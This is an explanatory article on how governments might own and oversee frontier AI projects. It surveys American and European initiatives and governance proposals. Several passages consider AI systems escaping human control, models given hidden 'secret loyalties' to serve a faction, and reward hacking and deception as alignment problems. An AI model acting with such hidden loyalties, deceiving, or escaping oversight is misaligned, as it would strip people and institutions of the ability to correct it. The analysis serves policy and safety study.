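# How to Govern a National or International AI Project: Mandate, Oversight and Safety Measures

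## What a government AI project is and what exists in 2026

A government AI project is a programme, owned or directed by one or more governments, to develop the most capable AI systems. Private companies do most of that work today. Since 2024, official advisers, politicians and researchers in North America and Europe have proposed that one or more states take over this work or take charge of the companies doing it. Some want to stay ahead of a rival power, some want to end their dependence on foreign suppliers, and some think a public authority should control a technology this dangerous. Critics say such a project could speed up a race between states or put too much power in a few hands. Governing such a project means deciding who owns it, what it may do, who can stop it and who checks the people in charge.

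### The basic terms

Developers make an AI model through a training run, an enormous computation over text, images and other data. Compute is the processing power used in that run, and researchers measure it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP.

The training run produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training. Copying is physically easy because a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

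A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, so the label keeps moving to newer systems. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, before or without public release. It matters more for a state than for a company, because a company eventually has to sell its model, whereas a government might use its best model for years in defence, intelligence or further AI research and never release it. Safety rules that apply only at release would not cover that model.

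Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary in how capable the AI must be, so a project with "AGI" in its mandate needs to say which definition it uses. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Since September 2026, however, President Donald Trump and his administration have used "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so an American "Super Intelligence" office is an office for AI in general.

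### The forms a project can take

Governments can involve themselves in AI development to very different degrees. Four forms mark out the range.

| Form | Who trains the models | What the government controls |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating office | Private companies | Its own agencies' plans and purchases |
| Shared research facility | Facility staff and the scientists who get access | The computers, the data and the terms of access |
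| Contracted companies | Private companies, to a government's order | Whatever the contract covers, such as goals, security and testing |
| Single state programme with a monopoly | The programme alone | The weights, the compute and the staff, plus a legal ban on rival training runs |

A president or minister can create a coordinating office in a day, usually without a new law, but the office has no model of its own and cannot order a company to stop. A shared facility lets the state withhold computing time, though only from people who cannot buy it elsewhere. Contracts bring in the companies' staff and know-how, but the government's control is limited to the contract's terms and ends when the contract does. A monopoly requires the most legal power, because the state must build AI itself, forbid others from doing so, and have some way to detect a large undeclared training run.

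These forms mix in practice. The US Army directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, but the chemical company DuPont built and ran its plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. A state-controlled AI programme could similarly keep today's companies in operation, and an outsider might struggle to tell it from a large procurement contract. A better way to distinguish them is by who has the authority to start and stop a training run.

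### How the idea entered policy

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It envisaged a programme that contracted companies rather than one run as a state laboratory. It asked Congress to give the executive branch multi-year contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the Secretary of Defense give the project top priority for scarce supplies. The recommendation did not specify who would run the programme or who would judge whether a model was safe.

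European politicians cited a different precedent, CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern jointly. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. People have since used the phrase "CERN for AI" for anything from a single laboratory founded by treaty to a set of research grants. The Commission's own attempt is closer to a set of grants.

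### The United States: Genesis and the Super Intelligence Force

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but its purpose is scientific discovery, not AGI. The Secretary of Energy runs it, and the president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies.

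Under the order, the Department of Energy combines its national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and federal scientific datasets on one platform. Researchers use it to train foundation models for particular scientific domains and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. Trump gave the Department 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. By October 2026 the first-year cohort had reached 297 projects, according to the Department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

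Genesis trains models, but the order does not call for a general-purpose frontier model. Companies provide access to their own frontier models. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* put industry's commitments at $2.5 billion in computing, model access and tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of a model), alongside more than $5 billion from around 15 federal agencies.

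The Mission has the powers of a research funder. The Secretary can set priorities for the Department's resources, sign research agreements with companies, vet the people who use the platform and make rules on who owns the results. The order does not let the Secretary inspect, approve or halt a company's training run. Its security provisions are fairly detailed, covering classification, supply chains, export controls and the vetting of outside collaborators, but it includes no procedure for testing the Mission's own models for dangerous capabilities. This gap is tolerable for a model of new battery materials but would be serious if the Mission moved on to general-purpose systems. A biology model may already call for such tests.

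The Secretary reports each year to the president, through the science adviser and the budget director. The order requires no report to Congress, but Congress controls the funding. FedScoop reported that both chambers turned down a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Department's AI and quantum office, and that Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of roughly $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Mission, says funding limits its scale. He disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

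The Super Intelligence Force is a coordinating office. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, days after AI executives had signed a voluntary White House Accord on policing themselves. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among the other members Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

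Clayton has said that the Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the role the federal government should play. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. According to the group's charter, which the Wall Street Journal saw and Cybernews summarised in *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the members will review AI risks and the present channels for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". This limits the recommendations to powers the government already has. The Force trains no models, and no published account describes a power to license companies or stop training runs. Any leverage it has comes from its members' other jobs, since the Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies and the Pentagon buys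 from them.

A month later the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that it targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI. The task force adds prosecutors to the effort, which still doesn't include an AI developer.

The US government buys the AI it uses for national security work. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial and open-source technology for their missions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He also told them to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).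 The instruction to guard frontier models goes beyond ordinary procurement because it gives the state the task of protecting privately owned models.

### Europe: RAISE and a seven-state laboratory

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the EU's counterpart to Genesis, with a much smaller budget. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) describes it as a "virtual institute" that pools computing power, data, talent and research funding. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) calls it a planned "CERN for AI". The comparison is loose because RAISE links existing facilities across Europe, while CERN has one large machine that physicists travel to, as Science Business pointed out in *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*.

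The Commission gave the pilot €108 million, a little over 0.1% of the €93.5 billion budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The EU also starts from a weak position. By the Commission's figures, it has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

The RAISE strategy leaves room for training frontier models. It refers to systems "beyond the current state of the art" and plans a European Network of Frontier AI Labs. The work announced so far is scientific. One €30 million grant call was for foundation models in areas such as materials science and climate change, and in October 2026 the French company Mistral AI and CERN announced a partnership to build a foundation model for physics. *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, an article in The Brussels Times, reported it as the largest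 in the field.

RAISE can award grants and computing time and collect voluntary pledges from companies and foundations, but it has no authority over private developers. Its governing structure is also unfinished. The pilot began in November 2025, and in June 2026 the Commission was still recruiting scientists for the academic advisory board, with applications open until September (era.gv.at, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026).

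On 2 December 2026, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched EFAI, the European Future AI Initiative, which the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes as a public-private venture in "sovereign AI research". Its structure is the closest of any existing plan to a multinational AI project. Libnanews's *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* explains that the states are preparing a public consortium to pool their computing capacity. The consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit laboratory, which will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help.

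The states are also considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a rough figure for a data-centre processor of the 2023 generation, a year's allotment would come to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about fourteen times the AI Act's threshold and enough to train a substantial general-purpose model. But the laboratory would have to use the full year's allotment on that one model, with the chips close enough together to work as a single machine. The founders have not said which sites will supply the hours, and they intend to share them among several projects.

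Accounts of the laboratory's purpose also differ. Telecompaper reported in *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* that the laboratory would work on frontier models and was expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews lists models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science, and says the laboratory's future management will choose the first programmes. The founders have not decided whether, or on what terms, the laboratory will publish its models' weights. With such an open mandate, the laboratory could become a frontier project or a well-equipped research institute.

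### Four failures to prevent

A full-scale project that puts a frontier model under government control could go wrong in ways that a grant programme cannot. The most direct risk is unsafe development, in which the project builds a system whose aims differ from what its developers intended, and then relies on it or fails to stop it. Companies run this risk too, but a state that builds the model is also the authority that would normally regulate the builder, and a classified programme keeps out independent researchers who might catch a mistake.

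A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the whole programme at once. If the justification for the project depends on a lead over a rival state, one theft can end that lead and give the rival a powerful model without the safeguards around it.

The people in charge might also use the project to seize power. Leaders who abuse their office have always needed soldiers, officials and analysts to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. AI systems that can do the same work might not, particularly if someone has given them a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Both American bodies report to the president, which is normal for a research programme and an advisory task force. The same reporting line would be far more dangerous if it were the only check on a model that could replace much of the civil service.

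Finally, a project may be too slow or too badly run to meet its purpose. Genesis has a ten-year goal, but Congress sets its budget each year, and RAISE spent much of its first year without a complete advisory board. A frontier project with the same problems would fall behind the companies it was meant to replace or direct, and the government might keep planning around a lead it no longer had.

Measures against one of these failures can make another more likely. Letting fewer people access the weights makes theft harder, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice an abuse. A board that can refuse a training run lowers the risk of an unsafe model, but it delays the project by weeks or months compared with a rival that has no such board.

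## Choosing between one state, a coalition and regulated companies

A designer must first decide who will own and direct the project, because the owner can start and stop training runs and takes most of the gains. The four main options for building AGI are a project run by one state, a joint project run by a limited group of states, a UN-led project open to every country, and development by private companies that governments regulate.

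The philosopher William MacAskill compares the four options in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, though he presents the proposal as work in progress. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. He defines AGI as AI that does essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He hesitates mainly because the arrangement would be unusual, a bureaucratic project may make bad decisions, and the coalition would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would.

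The table compares the options on five counts, assuming that each works roughly as its supporters intend.

| | Single state | Coalition of states | UN-led project | Regulated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Can pause without consulting partners, but the builder also regulates itself | Pooled resources may buy time for a pause | Ends the main race if China joins | Rivals can expose each other's failures, but delay costs market share |
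| Security | State-level protection at a few sites | Similar protection, but more governments to infiltrate | Hardest, with staff from nearly 200 countries | Several targets with uneven protection |
| Speed | Quick decisions after a disruptive start | Treaty talks first, then shared money and chips | Slowest to agree and to act | Work already under way |
| Legitimacy | Leaves out about 96% of the world's people | Broader, but still a small club | Highest | Depends on the regulator and on who can buy shares |
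| Concentration of power | Highest | Lower, if partners can block the leading state | Widely shared, including with authoritarian governments | Split between companies and the state, unless one company pulls far ahead |

### What a coalition adds

MacAskill prefers a coalition to an American project mainly because partners would make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely. Each country would fear losing out to the others, so it would demand checks before joining. Few leaders of democracies want to rule as dictators, so trusting a group of them is also less risky than trusting any one.

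A coalition works only if its partners keep their power after the project succeeds. The United States would have 52% of the votes and decide most questions alone. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), partners can get most of the benefits by having real influence over a few decisions. But their votes would have little effect if the country hosting the computers ignored them.

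A coalition's leading state may shut out its partners, as the United States did to Britain with the atomic bomb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, recounts that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full atomic cooperation after the war unless both sides ended it. Congress cut Britain off in 1946 with the McMahon Act, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. To guard against this, MacAskill proposes putting half the data centres outside the United States and giving every founding member's leaders access to a switch that can shut them down. Without such safeguards, a coalition could become a single-state project when shared control matters most.

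The second advantage MacAskill claims is a larger lead over rivals, since members would pool money and control of the chip supply. The money could matter a great deal because, on current trends, he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. His founding members include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. These four countries could offer the United States first place in the queue or threaten to withhold equipment. He concedes that such threats are far outside current politics, but thinks they would become plausible if leaders believed AGI was close.

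The case for a coalition is weaker on security because more governments would handle sensitive information, giving foreign intelligence services more people to recruit. MacAskill starts with the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) because they already share secrets, but the four chipmaking states are not members.

A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, whose absence is the greatest weakness of MacAskill's coalition. However, it would require larger concessions to authoritarian governments, and a dispute in the Security Council, where five countries have a veto, could paralyse it. The United States would also have to give up much of its present lead. If the leading countries refused to join, the project would not have the most capable model.

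### The argument for a single project

The case for a single project applies whether one state or a coalition owns it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson give the arguments for and against one in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

The argument for merging several companies that are close to AGI is that competition gives each a reason to shorten its safety tests, because a company that waits may lose to one that doesn't. Merging them removes that reason. It also pools their chips, so the merged project may move faster than any one company could and extend its lead over China. The project can then use that lead to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when extra safety work is most useful. MacAskill thinks such pauses would be very valuable, even if each lasted only a few months.

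Security should also improve, because the state has fewer systems to defend and can assign its best people to them. Having fewer developers also lowers the chance of a disaster. If each of four projects had an independent 5% chance of building a system that escaped control, the chance of at least one escape would be about 19%, compared with 5% for a single project. In practice, companies use similar methods, so their risks are not independent and the gap is smaller.

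### The argument against it

Hadshar and Davidson doubt most of these steps. Competition can improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. A regulator could also make every company run the same tests, which would remove much of the pressure to cut corners without requiring the companies to merge.

The gain in time over China is uncertain too. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. Pooling their chips adds four months, but reorganising the companies loses three, and China recovers two by centralising its own work. The merger has then shortened the lead to five months. These numbers are illustrative, but each effect is plausible. A government that justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, however long its lead.

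One very large project would be a more attractive target than several smaller ones, and rivals might attack it earlier and harder. It could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the US government could not secure several companies. Trump's June 2026 instruction to guard privately owned frontier models is a step toward securing them.

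Their central objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Today, if a company hid a dangerous capability or a secret loyalty in its model, its competitors would have the expertise to notice and a reason to speak up. A single project would have no competitors in the West. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. And it would work more closely with the government, because one president and a few officials can supervise one project far more closely than five. Designers could require the project to share its models or accept outside checks, but a monopoly could drop those rules later, whereas a company facing competition loses customers if it stops selling good products.

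A single project may also stick with one research approach, and if that approach has a hidden flaw, no independent team will be testing another.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it concentrates power, but they stress how unsure they are. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept more concentrated power in exchange for fewer developers and more time. They also say they would be wrong if the government could secure one project but not several, or if regulation failed to restrain competition.

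They reject the common claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but two can survive if total revenue is more than double the cost of training AGI. The leader might still widen its lead once AI automates AI research. To prevent this, a government could make the leader sell cheap access to nearly its best model, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. A government can also be heavily involved in several companies through contracts and partnerships.

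These ideas allow designs between one project and many. For instance, a central body could train and test the base model, while competing companies adapt it and sell access. Or companies could train their own models but need a central body's approval before building a much more capable one.

MacAskill, also writing for Forethought, prefers an international project. His view differs from this conclusion largely because he is considering a different kind of single project. Hadshar and Davidson fear a merger under the US government, while MacAskill proposes a monopoly whose foreign members can obstruct that government. The weight his proposal deserves therefore depends on whether those members could do so.

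### The Manhattan Trap

Much of the political support for a national project comes from the fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that this fear is a reason not to race. They accept the two assumptions that motivate racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

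On those assumptions, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. If the rival could steal the research instead, it would keep pace and the project would gain no lasting lead. Katzke and Futerman also think the advantage could be decisive only if capabilities rose extremely fast, since slower progress would let others catch up. They think such fast progress would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even a controlled system would endanger the state that built it, because anyone who could use it to defeat foreign armies could also use it to overpower domestic opponents.

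They conclude that the situation is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. An inspection system could therefore miss many violations and still keep both sides from racing.

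The result depends heavily on the value assigned to racing while the rival holds back. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival was holding back before doing the same. If it were above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they expect even the winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its democracy. A government that expected a safe victory would choose a higher one. They also describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it if the United States does not. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead.

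Inspection may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres. But companies have improved AI step by step through products they sell, so there may be no clear line between a commercial model and a forbidden one. A state could try to hide a data centre inside an existing industrial site. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. A government can also race without a national project, by using subsidies, export controls and military contracts.

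The assumption of decisive advantage is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, the case for racing is much weaker, and so is the trap. The paper notes that leaders who wrongly feared a first strike might still act rashly in a crisis. It also finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American crash programme could set off a race.

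A coalition without China has the same problem as an American project, and its greater resources might alarm China more. MacAskill proposes offering outsiders profits and promises to respect their sovereignty, but this reduces the danger only if they believe the offer.

### The first project as a world government

A project that won the race to AGI could end up governing the world without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes this as one possible outcome. It assumes that developers solve alignment, so the AI follows its instructions, and that the project's board has the final say over those instructions and so controls the AI and its successors. It also assumes that AGI quickly leads to superintelligence and that nobody checks the project's power in the meantime. The board could then automate almost the whole economy, disarm other states and stop anyone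 from building a rival system. Nobody could force the board to give power back, though it might choose to.

The last premise depends on who owns the project. A company is the easiest to restrain, because its own government has far more force and can take it over. A state project has no government above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they received the model weights. Both threats would be weaker against a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain. Such a coalition would therefore be more likely than a company to become a world government, and Forethought favours it partly because it would make a better one.

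Forethought says the world-government scenario makes the following recommendations more attractive, but leaves the overall judgement open. Governments should lead the first project, because corporate boards were not designed to exercise political power. The project should include several democracies, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. Its arrangements should be temporary, so that people can design a permanent system later with better advice. Outsiders should receive large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. Countries should have fixed, weighted votes, because one person, one vote would reward whichever country created digital citizens fastest.

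The case for limiting membership to democracies is more contentious. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while extending it to all eight billion people multiplies it by only about another 80. Forethought also cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the likely member countries. But the number of people represented is a poor measure of how well a government represents them, and billions of outsiders would still live under decisions they had no part in.

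The scenario depends on all of its premises holding. If shortages of chips or experimental data slowed progress, or competitors caught up or stole the weights, the project would be a powerful supplier instead of a government. If alignment failed, the board would not be in charge. Preferring a government project is also in tension with the fact that companies are the easiest owners to check. Forethought answers that a government would seize a company close to AGI anyway, in haste and without partners.

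### Open Global Investment

Bostrom tries to make that seizure less likely. He proposes leaving AGI development to companies and changing who owns them and what protects them. His Open Global Investment model has five elements:

1. Investors from around the world, including governments, can buy shares in the company or companies developing AGI.
2. Legal, political and technical protections reduce the risk that a government will confiscate those companies.
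3. The companies adopt stronger internal governance than large corporations usually have.
4. The host government sets the rules for responsible development, or enters a partnership with the companies.
5. Countries add international agreements as far as these are useful and achievable.

In Bostrom's example, a listed American company called AGI Corp sells shares to people and sovereign funds everywhere, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The US government can still inspect the company, block a product or halt development. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. A single company with a government licence would have the advantages and dangers of any monopoly.

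Bostrom thinks the model is practical because it is close to the present system. It relies on existing company law, needs little public money, and suits the executives and investors who would fight nationalisation. Foreign governments and wealthy individuals would gain a financial reason to defend the company's independence. Rivals could share in the company's success, which might make them less eager to race against it or sabotage it.

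Bostrom also argues that regulated companies would be fairer than an American state project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned a national project equally and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. The advantage over a coalition is smaller. The nine founding members of Intelsat for AGI have roughly 9% of the world's population, so equal ownership among their citizens would give about 0.91. These figures cover only the distribution of stakes, and citizens can influence a government without owning shares in it.

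Votes could be distributed much less equally than shares. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. A company could therefore sell shares to the whole world without giving up control, though Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely spread.

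He considers American property law a firmer basis for foreign participation than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, while the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes property, even from foreigners. But if the United States took shares that a foreign government had bought to have a say over AGI, that government might receive a fair price for them and still lose its say.

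Bostrom answered some of the other objections that readers raised on the forum LessWrong. One reader objected that founders and early investors would receive vast rewards for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments could tax extreme gains, but that confiscating investments made under existing rules would be wrong. Another reader said that profit had led people in the tobacco and fossil fuel industries to act against the public interest. Bostrom replied that officials also abuse their positions, and that regulators could restrict harmful business.

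A third reader asked what would stop a company from using its AGI to take over the world. Bostrom answered that there is a double veto, because the company and the host government can each refuse to build or release a system, whereas a state project has only one veto. This is his best argument against nationalisation, but it requires the company and the government to be independent of each other. He thinks very fast progress might call for officials inside the company and constant government supervision. Working that closely would make each side less likely to refuse the other.

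Another objection concerned China, where courts and company law protect foreign investors less reliably. Bostrom replied that a Chinese company would fit his model only if investors could trust those protections. The model would therefore do little to reassure anyone if the leading developer were in a country with weak courts.

### Conditions that favour each option

The size of the leader's margin affects every option. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence with a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level, each is most tempted to race. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, but its rival may use the pause to catch up if it isn't very worried about losing control.

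Sharing the gains with outsiders makes a pause easier to sustain, whoever owns the project. A simplified calculation illustrates this. Suppose that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise ensures victory, while pausing ensures defeat. If a safe win is worth 1 and defeat is worth nothing, racing is the better choice until a state considers catastrophe about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good (0.85 ÷ 0.15). If the loser still gets 0.3, the threshold falls to about 3.7 (0.55 ÷ 0.15).

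A single project is most useful when foreign rivals are far behind but domestic companies are close to each other, because competition between those companies wastes time that the country could spend on safety. Even then, a regulator able to halt all the companies at once could secure that time with less concentration of power. If foreign rivals are close, merging the companies gains little time and may provoke those rivals, so an agreement with them is worth more.

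If aligning superintelligence proves very hard, the best options reduce the number of developers and allow a long pause. If it proves fairly easy, the main danger comes from the people who control the AI, which favours having several regulated companies with broad ownership. Slow progress also favours companies, because it gives competitors time to catch up and regulators time to learn.

A single-state project looks best when AGI is too close to leave time for treaty talks, the state has a wide lead, and its courts and legislature can restrain its leaders. A coalition needs more time, and the leading state's partners must have something it cannot replace or seize. A UN-led project makes sense only if the major powers all come to see superintelligence as a threat to themselves and can check that none of them is building it in secret. A crisis could change political opinion quickly, so MacAskill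 thinks it is worth working out the details of an international project before any government asks for one.

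## Writing the mandate and founding the organisation

The owners of an AI project have to set out its purpose and limits in a founding text, such as a treaty, statute or executive order. Officials will apply that text years later, in situations its drafters did not foresee. If the wording is vague, the project's leaders will usually be the first to interpret it, and outsiders may not learn how they did so until a model exists. MacAskill's proposal for Forethought includes a plain-English draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI, so that readers can criticise specific clauses.

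### Purpose

A mandate to build AGI first is the easiest to write, and the US-China Commission recommended one in 2024. Staff would know what counts as success, but a manager who delayed a training run to test a model would be working against the stated purpose. The mandate also doesn't cover what to do after AGI is built. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that leaders should plan for this from the start, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence and without ending other states' sovereignty.

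She would let the leaders give up the goal of building AGI quickly. If they received compelling evidence that they could not build it safely, they would turn to diplomacy instead. The project would keep measuring how hard alignment is by studying problems such as deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task). Alignment may be fairly easy if the methods for reducing these problems keep working as models grow, and it is probably hard if they stop working.

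The word "compelling" is the weak point, because the people judging the evidence would have careers and budgets that depend on the work continuing. The text would have to name someone else to judge it. A drafter could also reverse the burden of proof, as Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its staff would start with models about as capable as existing ones and redesign them so that people can understand and limit what they do. They would move to more capable models slowly, and only after proving the current ones safe. If they couldn't, they would stop building and wait for new evidence.

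The two mandates lead to opposite results when the evidence is unclear. If half of a project's experts think that aligning superintelligence is feasible and half think it is not, the project stops under MAGIC's mandate but keeps its goal under Hastings-Woodhouse's, although she would also require a separate safety case before each new stage. Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so MAGIC might never get beyond its first stage. That may be the right outcome, but governments that had joined for medical discoveries and economic growth would have less reason to stay.

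MacAskill's draft gives the purpose as building "safe, secure and beneficial AGI" and defines each word. A model is safe if developers have tested it extensively to minimise the risk of losing control, and if it cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans. The first condition sets no maximum risk, so the project could claim to have met it even if the lowest achievable risk were 20%. A model is secure if nobody can steal it, even with a state-level cyberattack. This standard is so strict that leaders might come to treat it as an aspiration. The mandate would be harder to interpret loosely if it stated a maximum risk and named a body to estimate it.

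A statement of purpose can also include a spending rule. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint for a European laboratory from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a mission to pioneer "the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up useful applications. That mission could cover almost any AI research, but the blueprint also reserves at least 25% of computing and staff spending for foundational work, such as understanding how models reach their answers. An auditor can check whether the laboratory meets that percentage, though managers could still relabel ordinary development as foundational research.

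### Permitted and forbidden work

A mandate can also direct the project to speed up useful or protective capabilities relative to dangerous ones, an approach called differential AI development. MacAskill wants the project to favour AI that improves people's reasoning, decisions and cooperation, and to ban certain particularly dangerous uses. Outside the project, he most wants to restrict automated AI research, because it could let one developer pull far ahead of the rest. Other companies could continue to build models for medicine, education or law.

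This approach leaves much more AI available to the public than MAGIC would, and it focuses enforcement on the capability most likely to cause a sudden jump. But inspectors would have to draw a difficult line, because writing software is one of the main commercial uses of AI and also a large part of AI research. A company could train a model to write and test code for banks, and the same model might run experiments on new training methods. Helpful capabilities also overlap with harmful ones. For example, a system that helps diplomats anticipate the other side's moves could do the same for generals.

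MacAskill's restriction on AI research applies to outsiders, not to the project itself, which would eventually build superintelligence, presumably with the help of automated research. If the mandate only required the project to "prioritise beneficial capabilities", its leaders would be free to automate AI research on the first day, arguing that faster progress benefits everyone. Drafters would need to list the capabilities that require separate approval and specify what the project must finish first. They could require, for instance, that tools for detecting deception in models work at one level of capability before staff begin training at the next.

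MAGIC would follow a stricter order of work. It would begin with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, similar to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It would move to general-purpose systems only after staff had verified the narrow ones. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the safety research could also be dangerous. For example, publishing a method that gets the same performance from a smaller model would also make the largest models more powerful. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with member countries.

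### Exclusivity and the 10^27 limit

A project can leave other developers alone, restrict them above a certain size or forbid them to build advanced AI at all. Genesis and RAISE leave them alone, while MAGIC would forbid them to build it. MAGIC's members would make cloud-computing companies block any training run above a set size, and would verify each other's enforcement and control the supply of advanced chips. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the proposal, also gives MAGIC the task of preventing illegal development elsewhere. An organisation with that task would be policing its potential rivals, so a separate inspectorate would be safer.

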